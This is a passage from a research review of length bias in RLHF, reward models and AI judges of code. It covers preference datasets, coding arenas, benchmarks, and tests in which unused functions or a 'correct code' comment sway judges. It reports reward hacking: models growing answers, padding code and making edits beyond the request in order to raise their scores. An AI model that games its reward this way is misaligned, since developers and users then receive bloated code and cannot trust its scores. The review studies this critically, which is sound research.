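Changing the preference data had larger but inconsistent effects. Singhal and colleagues balanced each dataset by discarding pairs until the longer answer won as often as it lost at every size of length difference. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model predicted human choices only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated strongly with length. Stack, the technical dataset, was the only one of the three where balancing made answers both shorter and better liked. The model trained there with the balanced reward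 wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before RLHF, and the AI judges preferred them to those of ordinary RLHF in 57% of comparisons.

The failures on the other datasets led the researchers to look at how reward models learn. On most training pairs, the reward model never predicted with high confidence which answer was better. The pairs it did predict confidently were mostly ones where the longer answer was labeled as better. When a confident prediction was wrong, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher.

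Training the reward model therefore amplifies the preference for length before reinforcement learning begins. In WebGPT, raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but among eight answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The worked example assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' preference exactly, so it omits this step and may understate the total effect.

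Whether reinforcement learning lengthens answers depends on the reward. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, and its scores fell slightly with length, probably because refusals are short and harmless. RLHF with this reward did not make answers longer. DPO did lengthen answers on all three helpfulness datasets.

### Errors that reward models share

If a single reward model overvalues length by accident, averaging several should help. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested this with groups of five reward models that differed in their random starting points and pretraining text. They used each group's average score for RLHF and compared it with the scores of individual members.

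One task was to summarise Reddit posts, using human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The preferred summaries in these comparisons were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. After RLHF with the averaged reward, the summaries were twice as long in characters, far longer than the preferred summaries in the data. The longest passage copied from the post also doubled in length, though the data showed only a slight preference for longer copied passages.

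RLHF can make a feature more common even when the preference data doesn't favor it. In one chat assistant's data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained a list. After RLHF, roughly half of the answers did, both with the averaged reward and with three of its five members. On a third task, where the reward measured only whether a summary agreed with its source, the summaries became shorter and lost many of their numbers, because fewer claims leave fewer chances for error.

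Averaging did improve quality overall, but it couldn't remove an error that all five reward models shared. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with nearly identical accuracy on familiar data often scored the answers RLHF produced differently, and averaging reduced the damage from individual errors. They attribute the shared errors to RLHF moving the language model away from text like the training data, to regions where every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this. As the group of reward models grows, the result converges on the best policy for their average reward, so any bias in that average carries over to the policy.

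### How much of this still holds

Wang and colleagues treat Singhal and colleagues' result as established. They write that the most common form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better, is exploiting writing style, above all length. They also write that the models padded their answers with repetition and empty phrases. That claim is stronger than the length measurements support, since Singhal and colleagues thought the penalty had pushed the model towards more descriptive text.

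The effect looks much smaller with newer reward models. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on general requests, using GRPO, a β of 0.02 and a recent Skywork reward model. Without a length penalty, the average answer grew from 192 tokens to 204, an increase of 6%, compared with 130% on WebGPT. Fein and colleagues' results also suggest a smaller effect. Within a prompt, they found correlations between score and length of about 0.10 in absolute value on average, compared with the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues had found.

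Better reward models are probably part of the reason, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. The newer run started from a model that a developer had already tuned to give full answers, and a 256-token limit during training left little room for longer ones. It also lasted only 600 steps. In the worked example, a β of 0.02 would push the share of long programs above 99.9%, so a run that adds 12 tokens either optimized a much weaker preference for length or stopped well short of the optimum.

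All these studies measured whole answers, and most of the answers were prose. Stack comes closest to programming. In one published example, a user asked how to write a loop with the C preprocessor, which edits program text before compilation. The starting model replied with four short points, and the trained model replied with three longer ones, two of which contained code. But Singhal and colleagues did not count code separately from explanation in the Stack answers or run any of the code.

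## Do programmers favour longer code?

Most of the raters described so far judged prose, and few had to use what they chose. Programmers who accept code have to read it, run it and perhaps maintain it, so they may be less likely to favour longer code. The evidence differs by setting. Programmers choosing between two completions favoured the longer one, those choosing between two edits seemed to favour the shorter, and software engineers comparing chat answers about code picked ones that were longer on average.

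### Choosing between completions

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Visual Studio Code extension that collects votes from programmers during their ordinary work. When a programmer pauses for half a second, two anonymous models each continue the code, and the extension shows both continuations, one above the other. Pressing Tab inserts the upper one, Shift+Tab the lower one, and typing on rejects both. Each insertion counts as a vote. In three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

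The models' output here is only code, with no chat answer around it, so these votes give an estimate of how people respond to code length. Chi and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula as the French arena's style control, with a score for each model and extra terms for differences in length and speed. The coefficient for length was 0.21 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.32), so people tended to accept the longer completion when two models were equally strong. On the same scale, the most and least preferred of the ten models differed by 0.23.

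The coefficient is harder to convert into a win rate because Chi and colleagues don't define the unit of their "normalized difference" in length. If the unit is a standard deviation, a completion one unit longer than the other wins about 55% of the time. If the difference is instead divided by the combined length, a completion twice as long as the other wins about 52% of the time.

Either figure may understate the preference among people who compared the two completions. Voters chose the upper one 86% of the time. The extension randomised the order, so this habit didn't favour longer completions, but it added votes that had little to do with content. If 72% of voters always took the upper completion and the other 28% chose on merit, the upper one would win 86% of the time. An overall win rate of 55% for longer completions would then mean that voters who compared the two chose the longer one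 nearly 70% of the time. The true share of automatic votes is probably lower, since people took a median of six seconds to accept the upper completion.

Programmers have good reasons to want a longer completion. One that finishes the function saves more typing than one that finishes only the line. The extension also cut completions off at 20 lines by default, so voters seldom had the chance to reject a very bloated one. In the French arena, too, length was most strongly associated with winning among short answers. Chi and colleagues didn't test whether the extra lines were necessary, so their coefficient shows a preference for length but not how much of it is bias.

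### Choosing between edits

Copilot Arena also collects votes on edits. The programmer highlights some code and types an instruction, and two models' proposals appear side by side as diffs, marking the lines to remove and add. LMArena's *Copilot Arena's Code Editing Leaderboard and Insights* covers about 3,000 of these votes, on six leading models of 2024. The requests were small and specific, with a median instruction of 34 characters and a median selection of 138 tokens, from files that averaged about 4,500 tokens. They included fixing errors, speeding up code and writing tests.

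LMArena compared the length of each model's responses with the model's popularity and found that people tended to prefer shorter responses. It noted that earlier work had found the opposite, and warned that length might be correlated with model quality.

That warning is important here because the comparison is between six models, not between the two edits in each vote. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the clear favourite, and Llama-3.1-405b lost most of its comparisons with every other model. If the better models wrote shorter edits, the pattern would appear even if no voter cared about length. The analysis of completions largely avoids this problem by giving each model its own score, but LMArena didn't publish a similar coefficient for edits. Some of the apparent difference between completions and edits may therefore come from the method.

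It would still make sense for people to value brevity more in an edit than in a completion. A completion supplies code that the programmer would otherwise have to write, whereas an edit changes code that they already have and may understand. In the earlier example of a one-character fix, a model that substituted the class would leave the programmer 22 added lines to check. Those extra lines are harder to notice in a chat answer that prints only the finished program.

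LMArena's measure doesn't capture this cost directly, because it counts the tokens in the response and not the size of the edit.

### Choosing between chat answers

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest comparison of chat answers about code. The dataset, from the chip company NVIDIA, has 40,476 preference pairs, of which 8,857 concern code in 14 programming languages. Each code pair consists of answers from two of 17 models and was judged by three to five people who had worked in software engineering. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed best. The table gives the average length of the answers in characters.

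| Subject | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,803 | 1,659 | 8.7% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 1,785 | 1,614 | 10.6% |
| Code | 2,285 | 1,914 | 19.4% |
| Languages other than English | 1,130 | 1,091 | 3.6% |

The difference is largest for code, at about 0.3 standard deviations. The instructions told raters that verbosity should usually have no direct effect on their choice, and that they should slightly prefer the shorter of two answers they considered tied. But the instructions also told raters of code to check whether the program had enough comments, which gives an advantage to longer programs.

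Raters used words about length or detail in 38.0% of the reasons they gave for their choices on code, compared with 31.3% for general questions. Wang, Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction about comments. Their word list includes both "concise" and "detailed", so the count doesn't show whether raters preferred longer or shorter code.

These lengths also cover explanation and code together, and the researchers give no separate figure for the code. At least some of the difference was in the explanation. Outside the code blocks, preferred answers averaged 5.8 list items, compared with 4.4 in rejected ones, and had more bold text. The 17 models ranged from 2 billion parameters to hundreds of billions, and the larger ones may have written answers that were both longer and more often correct. The comparison doesn't adjust for this, so model quality could explain the preference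 for longer answers here, just as it could explain the preference for shorter edits in Copilot Arena.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues defend long answers by arguing that readers can quickly skip the parts they don't need, which is easier than asking a follow-up question. This is a reasonable argument for a long explanation that accompanies a program, but a weaker one for extra code inside the program, because anyone who later changes the program has to work out whether those lines matter.

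### What a reward model learned from these choices

The same researchers trained reward models on different parts of the dataset and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted in the easy comparisons, and the wrong answer is in the hard ones. The reward model trained only on the code pairs picked the correct answer in 94.0% of easy comparisons but only 52.2% of hard ones, barely better than chance. Reward models trained only on the general or scientific pairs scored about 90% on the easy comparisons and 68% to 70% on the hard ones.

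The benchmark covers chat, mathematics and safety as well as code, so training on the software engineers' choices appears to have given the reward model a preference for style that also affected its judgements outside code. It was not especially good at recognising correct code, scoring 65.5% on the benchmark's code questions, compared with 68.5% for the reward model trained on scientific pairs. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that it scored lower because the benchmark tests only correctness, while their raters also considered comments and coding style.

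The researchers trained another reward model on the general, scientific and code pairs together. It chose a correct answer over a wrong one 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was verbose. They then used it to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, with a β of 0.01. The average answer on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, grew from 3,790 to 13,133 characters, about three and a half times as long, although the preferred answers in the training data had been only 9% to 19% longer than the rejected ones.

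When asked to write a folk tune in a text-based musical notation, the original model gave a tune and a short explanation. The trained model added a guide to the notation, a list of software and tips for composing. The average response length on WildBench fell slightly, to 3,607 characters, with a reward model trained on the pairs in other languages, where preferred answers were only 3.6% longer than rejected ones.

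This result is a strong counterexample to the idea that newer reward models no longer cause much growth in length. The much smaller growth in Lamparth and colleagues' run may be due in large part to its tight length limit. Some of the growth here may have been useful. The trained model's score on WildBench's coding requests rose from 51.7 to 62.0, although a language model did the scoring and may itself have favoured longer responses. The researchers did not measure how much of the growth was in programs and how much was in the text around them.

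### Choosing after running the code

In all these settings, people can choose a program without running it. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue that such choices are unreliable because people often misjudge whether code works until they see it run. Their website runs programs from two anonymous models and shows the results side by side. A voter can click through a web page or play a game, change the code, and then choose one answer, call a tie or reject both. In one example, two models wrote code for a photo gallery. It was hard to tell which was better from the code, but obvious from the running pages.

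Zhuo and colleagues ranked ten models using 4,731 votes from conversations in which the website had run the code. They repeated the ranking for pairs that used the same software environment and for pairs in the same language. Their analysis of the votes doesn't adjust for length or compare the lengths of winning and losing programs, so it doesn't show whether people who run code prefer longer programs.

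There are plausible arguments on both sides. Wang, Tian and colleagues suggest in their survey of reward hacking that raters treat length as a sign of quality when they can't assess an answer. If so, raters who run the program should rely on length less and prefer a short program that works to a long one that crashes.

But running a program doesn't reveal unnecessary code. The 3-line and 23-line functions from the first section return the same numbers, so a voter who looks only at the results has no reason to prefer the shorter one. Voters also tended to look briefly, with the interaction lasting 30 seconds or less in 72% of the sessions for which Zhuo and colleagues recorded clicks and typing. Visible features also take code to build. One user tested a page for planning events, called it boring, and asked for more emojis, graphics and colour. A preference for a richer page would lengthen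 the program for a reason the user cares about, but the vote would not discourage unnecessary lines added along with those features.

The website's instructions required every model to explain its solution and to include example test cases in command-line programs. Some of the extra text and code therefore resulted from these instructions, which complicates any later study of length in these votes.

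### How much programmers disagree

Two experienced programmers re-judged 470 BigCodeArena comparisons without seeing the original votes. They agreed with the original voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time. People agree much less when both programs work and differ only in style.

In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) studied such differences using 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in a pair solved the same problem but differed in comments, readability, division into functions, or the time and memory they needed. For the pairs about comments, the researchers had a language model add comments to programs that had few, then checked the results by hand. On average, the share of lines that were comments was 26 percentage points higher in the version with added comments. These pairs come close to testing length with the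 program's behaviour held fixed, although comments can help a reader in a way that redundant code can't.

The raters were 73 people with a background in software engineering and a degree in computer science. For each pair of programs, three raters said which one they would choose in their daily work, on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral option. In one pair, both programs calculated Fibonacci numbers, but the first had two lines of comments and the second had comments explaining nearly every step. One rater gave a 5, strongly preferring the heavily commented program, while the other two each gave a 1, preferring the sparsely commented one.

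To measure disagreement, Mokhova and colleagues took the average gap between two experts' ratings of the same pair:

| Difference between the programs | Average gap between two experts |
|---|---|
| Comments | 1.93 |
| Division into functions | 1.81 |
| Time and memory needed | 1.67 |
| Readability | 1.49 |

If experts had picked each of the six ratings at random with equal probability, the expected gap would be 35/18, or about 1.94. Two experts therefore disagreed about comments about as much as if they had rated at random. This benchmark is approximate because real raters don't use all six ratings equally often. The gap could reflect programmers with fixed opposing tastes, or programmers who want comments in some programs and not in others. An earlier survey of 25 developers for the same study suggests that both happen, since the developers said these choices depended on the project as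 well as on personal habit.

These figures measure how much experts disagreed, not which version they favoured overall, so they don't show whether programmers generally prefer longer code. They do suggest that preferences for comments vary widely between people, whatever the average. Preferences for other additions vary too. In the edit that Mittal and colleagues describe, the developer wanted more comments and less error handling, so a general preference for longer or shorter code would not have predicted the choice. One of Mokhova and colleagues' experts favoured a plain program for finding a greatest common divisor because the alternative also calculated coefficients that the task didn't require.

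This disagreement gives the developer of a language model a lot of influence over the result. If half the raters want heavy comments and half don't, the best-fitting reward model scores the two versions equally. An instruction to check for sufficient comments, like the one in HelpSteer3-Preference, could raise the share of raters who choose heavy comments to 60%. Training could then lead the model to write heavily commented code for nearly everyone, including the programmers who dislike it.

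### Accepted suggestions as a training signal

A coding assistant can collect preferences without an arena, because programmers accept or ignore each suggestion it offers. The assistant's developer could use those choices as a reward. In Copilot Arena, programmers vote by accepting a suggestion, so the votes give some idea of what such a reward would measure.

Ignored suggestions are hard to interpret. Copilot Arena served more than 4.5 million suggestions and received roughly one vote for every 390. A programmer may ignore a suggestion because it is wrong, they already know what to type, or it arrived too late. Chi and colleagues found that the longer people waited, the less likely they were to accept either completion. Longer completions generally take more time to generate, so a model rewarded for acceptance could learn to write short ones even if programmers prefer long ones when they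 see both. Copilot Arena's comparison of lengths mostly avoids this effect because the extension waits for the slower model before showing either completion.

The result also depends on what the developer rewards. Suppose programmers accept 40% of three-line suggestions and 20% of twelve-line ones. Rewarding each acceptance favours the short suggestions by two to one, but rewarding each accepted line favours the long ones by the same ratio, because they average 2.4 accepted lines per suggestion, compared with 1.2 for the short ones.

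Both rewards come too early to reflect the problems that unnecessary code causes. In Copilot Arena, the median vote came seven seconds after the completions appeared, before the programmer could have done much with the code. Chi and colleagues propose that later work also measure persistence, which is how much of the accepted code remains in the program. If programmers keep all of the three-line suggestions they accept but only five lines of each twelve-line one, the short suggestions regain the advantage, with an average of 1.2 surviving lines per suggestion shown against 1.0 for the long ones. But persistence only penalises lines that someone deletes, and redundant code that works can stay in a program for years.

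## Do reward models and AI judges favour length when they grade code?

Programmers have no single preference about code length, and developers of language models seldom ask them about each program a model writes in training. A reward model or an AI judge can grade the program instead, usually without running it, and its preferences may differ from theirs. In chat, some AI judges give more credit for explanation than programmers do. The evidence that AI judges favour longer programs is much weaker, and whether they favour or penalise length depends on the judge and on what the extra lines contain.

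### How well do they predict programmers' choices?

Mittal and colleagues compared reward models and AI judges with about 500 human choices in each of three settings. The code completions came from Copilot Arena, the code edits from EDIT-Bench, a similar collection, and the chat answers from Chatbot Arena. For completions, they kept only votes for the second of the two options shown, to limit the effect of users accepting the first out of habit.

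Thirteen models then had to predict each choice: seven general-purpose language models, four language models trained specifically as judges, and two reward models. The language models were instructed not to let length influence them. Each saw every pair twice, in opposite orders, and the table gives its accuracy on pairs where it picked the same answer both times. Order makes no difference to the reward models.

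| Judge | Completions | Edits | Chat answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI judge in each setting | 68.1% | 56.1% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.7% | 53.4% | 62.3% |
| PairRM (reward model) | 50.6% | 47.0% | 51.8% |
| GRM-Gemma-2B (reward model) | 60.8% | 45.8% | 53.4% |

Even the best judge of edits scored only 6 points above the 50% expected from guessing. The figures for AI judges also overstate their accuracy, because they exclude every pair on which a judge changed its verdict when the order of the responses was reversed. Atla Selene 1 had the top score in chat, but it gave the same verdict in both orders for only about 36% of pairs.

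Some of these errors may arise because people disagree about which response is better. Mittal and colleagues asked other people to choose again from 30 pairs of responses in each setting. The majority agreed with the original programmer on 25 of the 30 completion pairs, 21 of the chat pairs and 20 of the edit pairs. A judge that always agreed with the typical programmer would therefore still differ from many individual programmers' choices.

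The reward models did worse. With 500 pairs, chance alone can shift accuracy by about 4 points either way, so only GRM-Gemma-2B on completions clearly beat guessing. Both models are small. PairRM has 0.4 billion parameters and GRM-Gemma-2B has 2 billion. PairRM can also read only 2,048 tokens, but its accuracy was just 50% to 54% even on pairs that fit. These results are weak evidence about the much larger reward models that developers can use for training.

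### What did the judges give credit for?

To explain the disagreements, Mittal and colleagues drew up ten criteria for each setting. GPT-4o proposed some after comparing the answers in sample pairs, and three engineers supplied others by explaining which answers they preferred. GPT-5.1 then recorded which answer in each pair did better on each criterion, or that neither did. The researchers used logistic regression to predict choices from these records, much as style control does from differences in length and formatting. They fitted it once to the programmers' choices and once to each judge's, with one coefficient for each criterion. A higher coefficient for a judge than for the programmers means that the judge gave that criterion more weight.

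In chat, GPT-5, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Skywork Critic all gave significantly more weight to "code explanation and clarity" than programmers did, with gaps of 0.28 to 0.36. If programmers were indifferent to this criterion, a gap of 0.3 would mean that the judge chose the better-explained answer 57% of the time, other things being equal. Mittal and colleagues summarise this as judges preferring longer explanations and people preferring shorter ones.

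That summary goes a little beyond the measurement. The criterion contrasts a clear, detailed explanation with one that lacks clarity and detail, so it doesn't measure length separately. A gap also doesn't show that people wanted less explanation, since coefficients of 0.4 for the judge and 0.1 for people would produce the same gap as 0.2 and −0.1. The researchers had also left out requests that were mainly for an explanation, so the remaining users mostly wanted code. People who had asked how something works might have agreed with the judges.

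Favouring longer explanations is also different from favouring longer programs. Every setting had a criterion for conciseness, which the researchers illustrated for completions and edits with `return sum(xs)` as opposed to a loop that adds up the same numbers. None of the 13 judges differed significantly from programmers on conciseness in any setting. Nor did any differ significantly on error handling in completions and edits, despite the earlier case in which a developer favoured less of it and an AI judge favoured more. These comparisons could still miss a small difference, or a preference for longer code that judges and programmers share.

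Judges often seemed to favour additions for clarity less than programmers did. In completions, five of the 13 judges gave explicit, self-explanatory code less weight than programmers did, by 0.50 to 0.92. One pair of completions calculated how long a stock's price had stayed at or below that day's price. One version set the first day's result on a separate line, and the other handled it in the loop. The programmer chose the version with the separate line, while five of the eight judges with a consistent verdict chose the other. In edits, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-70B also gave clarity and documentation less weight than programmers did, although Skywork Critic gave them more.

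The best hint of a preference for bigger programs is the extra weight some models gave to generality and modularity. In completions, o3-mini and GRM-Gemma-2B gave more weight than programmers did to code that handles many kinds of input. Skywork Critic gave more weight than programmers did to modular code in edits and chat. The 23-line class from the first section would probably score well on these criteria. In edits, GRM-Gemma-2B also favoured careful handling of data types and errors, which usually takes extra lines, but it predicted which edit the programmer wanted no better than chance.

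All these gaps need some caution. Thirteen judges and 30 criteria make 390 comparisons, of which 35 were significant at the 5% threshold, but about 20 would be significant by chance. The test for individual judges also treated the programmers' coefficients as exact, although they too came from only about 500 choices. An error in the programmers' coefficient would shift every judge's gap in the same direction, so finding the same gap in several judges is weaker evidence than it seems.

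### Larger reward models

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested more than 50 reward models, some with over 70 billion parameters. Its benchmark has about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages and covers five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability. More than half of the pairs concern correctness.

Most of the readability pairs come from commits, which are recorded changes to a software project. The researchers looked for commits that changed a single file, and used several language models to select those with one clear purpose, such as improving style. They treated the file after the commit as the better answer and the file before it as the worse one. A language model then wrote a request that both versions could answer.

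The table shows how often five of the reward models scored the better program higher. Paul and colleagues trained the last one themselves on more than 350,000 pairs covering the same five criteria.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 57.9% | 40.5% | 46.4% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8% | 61.3% | 66.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
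| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3% | 64.6% | 71.6% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 67.1% | 77.2% | 75.5% | 78.3% |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 85.0% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 94.6% |

Paul and colleagues call existing reward models largely unusable for criteria such as efficiency and security, with scores that are often no better than random. That is fair for AceCodeRM-32B, a reward model specialised in code, which picked the more readable program less than half the time, but too harsh for Athene-RM-70B, which picked it about three times in four. All the existing models in the table were much better at recognising a correct program than a readable one.

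These results don't show whether the reward models favour length, because the main analysis doesn't control for length or comments. This matters most for readability, since a commit may improve a file by shortening it, such as by deleting duplicate code, or by lengthening it, such as by adding comments or splitting a long function. If the commit lengthened the file in three-quarters of the roughly 1,500 readability pairs, a reward model could match Athene-RM-70B's accuracy by always choosing the longer file. If most of the files became shorter, a preference for length could explain some of the poor scores. Reporting accuracy separately for commits that lengthened the file and those that shortened it would help to distinguish these possibilities.

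Paul and colleagues ran a robustness test on pairs of correct and incorrect programs that contained tricks for misleading a judge. On the Python pairs, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward chose the correct program only 55.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% for Themis-RM-32B. But they report a single accuracy for all the tricks together, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of padding.

The training experiments suggest that a reward model learns little about readability from correctness pairs alone. An 8-billion-parameter version trained only on those pairs reached 90.3% accuracy on correctness but 62.3% on readability. Training on all five kinds of pair raised readability to 86.1% and correctness to 91.8%. Accuracy on readability fell to 82.5% when the instruction listed all five criteria instead of naming the one to apply.

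Reward models may influence code less than prose. Paul and colleagues write that developers generally avoid reward models when training language models to program, and rely mostly on test-based rewards. Where this is true, a reward model's length bias would affect code mainly through training on general chat.

### Adding code that does nothing

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges on programs padded with code that doesn't change their behaviour. Fein and colleagues tested reward models in a similar way, using padded mathematics solutions. Moon, Hwang and colleagues took 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each, and removed all comments from the solutions. Six AI judges read each program and decided whether it was correct.

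The researchers then inserted an unused function at the top of each program. The function was real code from a solution to another problem, so it looked well written. A judge that understood the program would give the same verdict as before.

Adding a single unused function to a program changed many of the judges' verdicts, but in no consistent direction. In Python, GPT-4o became stricter, accepting 77.7% of correct programs, down from 84.7%, and 32.8% of incorrect ones, down from 36.9%. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted more of both. Soumik found a similar split between judges with padded prose.

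With more unused functions, the effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash became much clearer:

| Unused functions | Length relative to the original | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 4.5 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 5.9 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

When programs contained eight unused functions, the judge's acceptance rate was about 10 percentage points higher for correct programs and 17 points higher for incorrect ones. If a developer used these verdicts as a reward, a language model could score higher by padding its code, and would gain most from padding incorrect programs.

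Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity. The extra functions might have influenced the judge because they looked like a sign of skill, in which case the same number of blank or trivial lines would have had less effect. Their test of variable names has a similar ambiguity. When they replaced the names with random letters, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted more programs with names of just two letters, and still more as the names grew longer. Random names make code harder for people to read, so clarity doesn't explain the increase.

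A comment's content could matter more than its length. Adding the two-word comment "correct code" to incorrect Python programs raised the share that Llama-3.1-70B accepted from 16.5% to 41.9%. Judges usually became stricter when comments misdescribed the task or when the programmer claimed in them to be a beginner. Moon and colleagues didn't add accurate explanatory comments, so their results don't show how judges respond to ordinary comments.

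Even when Gemini 2.0 Flash was asked to write test cases before judging, adding one unused function raised its acceptance of correct programs by 4.0 points and of incorrect ones by 5.2 points. All six judges were models from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may be less affected. The study tested whether judges could tell if a program works, not which of two programs they would choose, so a judge could accept a padded program as correct and still prefer the clean one.

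*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) used pairs of answers, one that had passed its tests and one that had failed, but varied only how the code was described to the judge. A note described the first answer as "extended, highly detailed" and the second as concise, whatever their actual lengths. With the note, the small model Qwen3-4B chose the first answer less often. Averaged over both orders of the answers, the first answer's share of verdicts fell from about 46% to 39% when the task was to write a program, and from 44% to 31% when it was to write a test.

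So this judge seemed to penalise length, at least when the length was stated. The evidence is limited because the judge may react differently to the word "extended" than to a program that is actually long. Zhao and colleagues also report that a general-purpose Qwen judge gave a usable verdict on only about 44% of inputs.

### Checklists that reward additions

Even an accurate judge can encourage long answers if its grading criteria mostly reward including things. Developers increasingly grade answers with a checklist, or rubric, written for each request. The judge decides whether the answer satisfies each item, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight. An item can also describe something the answer should avoid, in which case the answer earns the weight by leaving it out.

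Suppose a developer writes this checklist for the function that averages numbers above a cutoff:

| Item | Weight | 3-line program | 23-line program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the right average | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Handles the case where no number qualifies | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Checks the types of its inputs | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Documents the function | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contains no unnecessary code | 1 | 1 | 0 |
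| Total | 10 | 7 | 9 |

The judge has graded every item correctly, but the longer program scores 0.9 and the shorter one 0.7. The item about unnecessary code would need a weight of more than 3 to reverse the result. Good items of this kind are also harder to write, because a developer can list what a program should contain more easily than all the ways it might be bloated.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions. The reward came from a strong AI judge applying checklists. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

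The researchers classified 12,956 checklist items by what each required. Items that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, carried 90.2% of the weight. Items that required the absence of errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, answers came to satisfy more of the first kind (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) and slightly fewer of the second (down from 51.6% to 49.6%).

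Across eight stages of training, longer answers to the same question tended to satisfy more of the checklist's presence items, with a correlation of 0.525, while the correlation for absence items was about zero. This fits the idea that the model became more verbose because longer answers satisfied more of the checklist, but Mahmoud and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational. Length and checklist scores both rose during training, so they could be correlated even if the extra length had not earned the extra reward. Repeating the training with a different balance of presence and absence items would provide stronger evidence.

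A panel of three stronger AI judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when using the checklists, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when rating overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness also fell. The instructions for the overall ratings mentioned padding and repetition, which may be one reason the judges marked the long answers down.

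A better judge reduced the growth in length but didn't prevent it. Answers became 2.8 times as long with the strong judge and 4.1 times as long with GPT-4o-mini, which more often credited answers for items they had not satisfied. On science questions, the figures were 1.6 and 2.4 times.

None of this training involved code, and a checklist for a program might be better balanced, because many of its items could concern behaviour that a short program can provide as well as a long one. But items that ask for comments, input checks or usage examples directly reward additions, as did the instruction in HelpSteer3-Preference to look for sufficient comments. If an AI judge also measured the quality of the code, a developer might not notice it getting longer, since Kadam points out that length bias can distort such a judge's readability scores too.

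## Does code also grow when the reward only counts passing tests?

Paul and colleagues say developers mostly rely on test-based rewards when they train models to program. These rewards involve no judge that could favour length, so if code or edits also grow under them, length bias can't be the whole explanation.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) reports that models' patches, meaning their changes to existing software, have been getting larger. It used two AI judges to label patches that solved the task but were longer than the human fix. Both judges found needlessly wordy code in about 60% of these patches, and changes beyond the request in 50–65%. The trend across successive models doesn't show the cause, because developers change the data, the rewards and the surrounding tools at the same time. Tools may matter too, since *Refine After Generation* (2026) found far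 larger patches from repair systems that revise their work repeatedly. Measuring the reward's effect requires an experiment that changes only the reward.

### Training on tests alone

In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke and colleagues trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a hardware description language. For training data, they had a model write 32 buggy variants of each correct program, kept the four that differed most from one another, and dropped any that still passed the tests. This left about 10,000 buggy programs in Python and 11,000 in Verilog. During GRPO training, the model sampled eight repairs of each buggy program, and each repair scored 1 if it passed the tests and 0 if it failed.

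The researchers measured the size of each edit relative to the program:

edit cost = lines inserted, deleted or replaced / lines in the buggy program

For the three-line function in the first section, the penalty is 1/3 for changing `>=` to `>` and 1 for rewriting every line. Inserted lines also count, so the penalty can exceed 1. Comments and spacing don't count.

As training continued, more repairs passed the tests, but the edit cost rose above 0.6, which means more than 12 changed lines in a 20-line program.

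Ke and colleagues then tested the models on 164 Python functions and 352 Verilog programs. Besides pass@1, they reported the share of repairs that passed the tests with an edit no larger than the reference fix. The last column below divides this share by pass@1 to show what proportion of passing repairs were this small.

| Model and language | Reward in training | Pass@1 | Correct and minimal | Minimal among passing |
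|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Python | Before training | 86.28% | 60.67% | 70% |
| 7B, Python | Tests only | 89.82% | 47.44% | 53% |
| 7B, Python | Tests and edit size | 91.19% | 81.62% | 90% |
| 3B, Python | Before training | 53.78% | 33.72% | 63% |
| 3B, Python | Tests only | 80.52% | 34.27% | 43% |
| 3B, Python | Tests and edit size | 79.05% | 67.96% | 86% |
| 7B, Verilog | Before training | 57.36% | 36.70% | 64% |
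| 7B, Verilog | Tests only | 68.37% | 8.49% | 12% |
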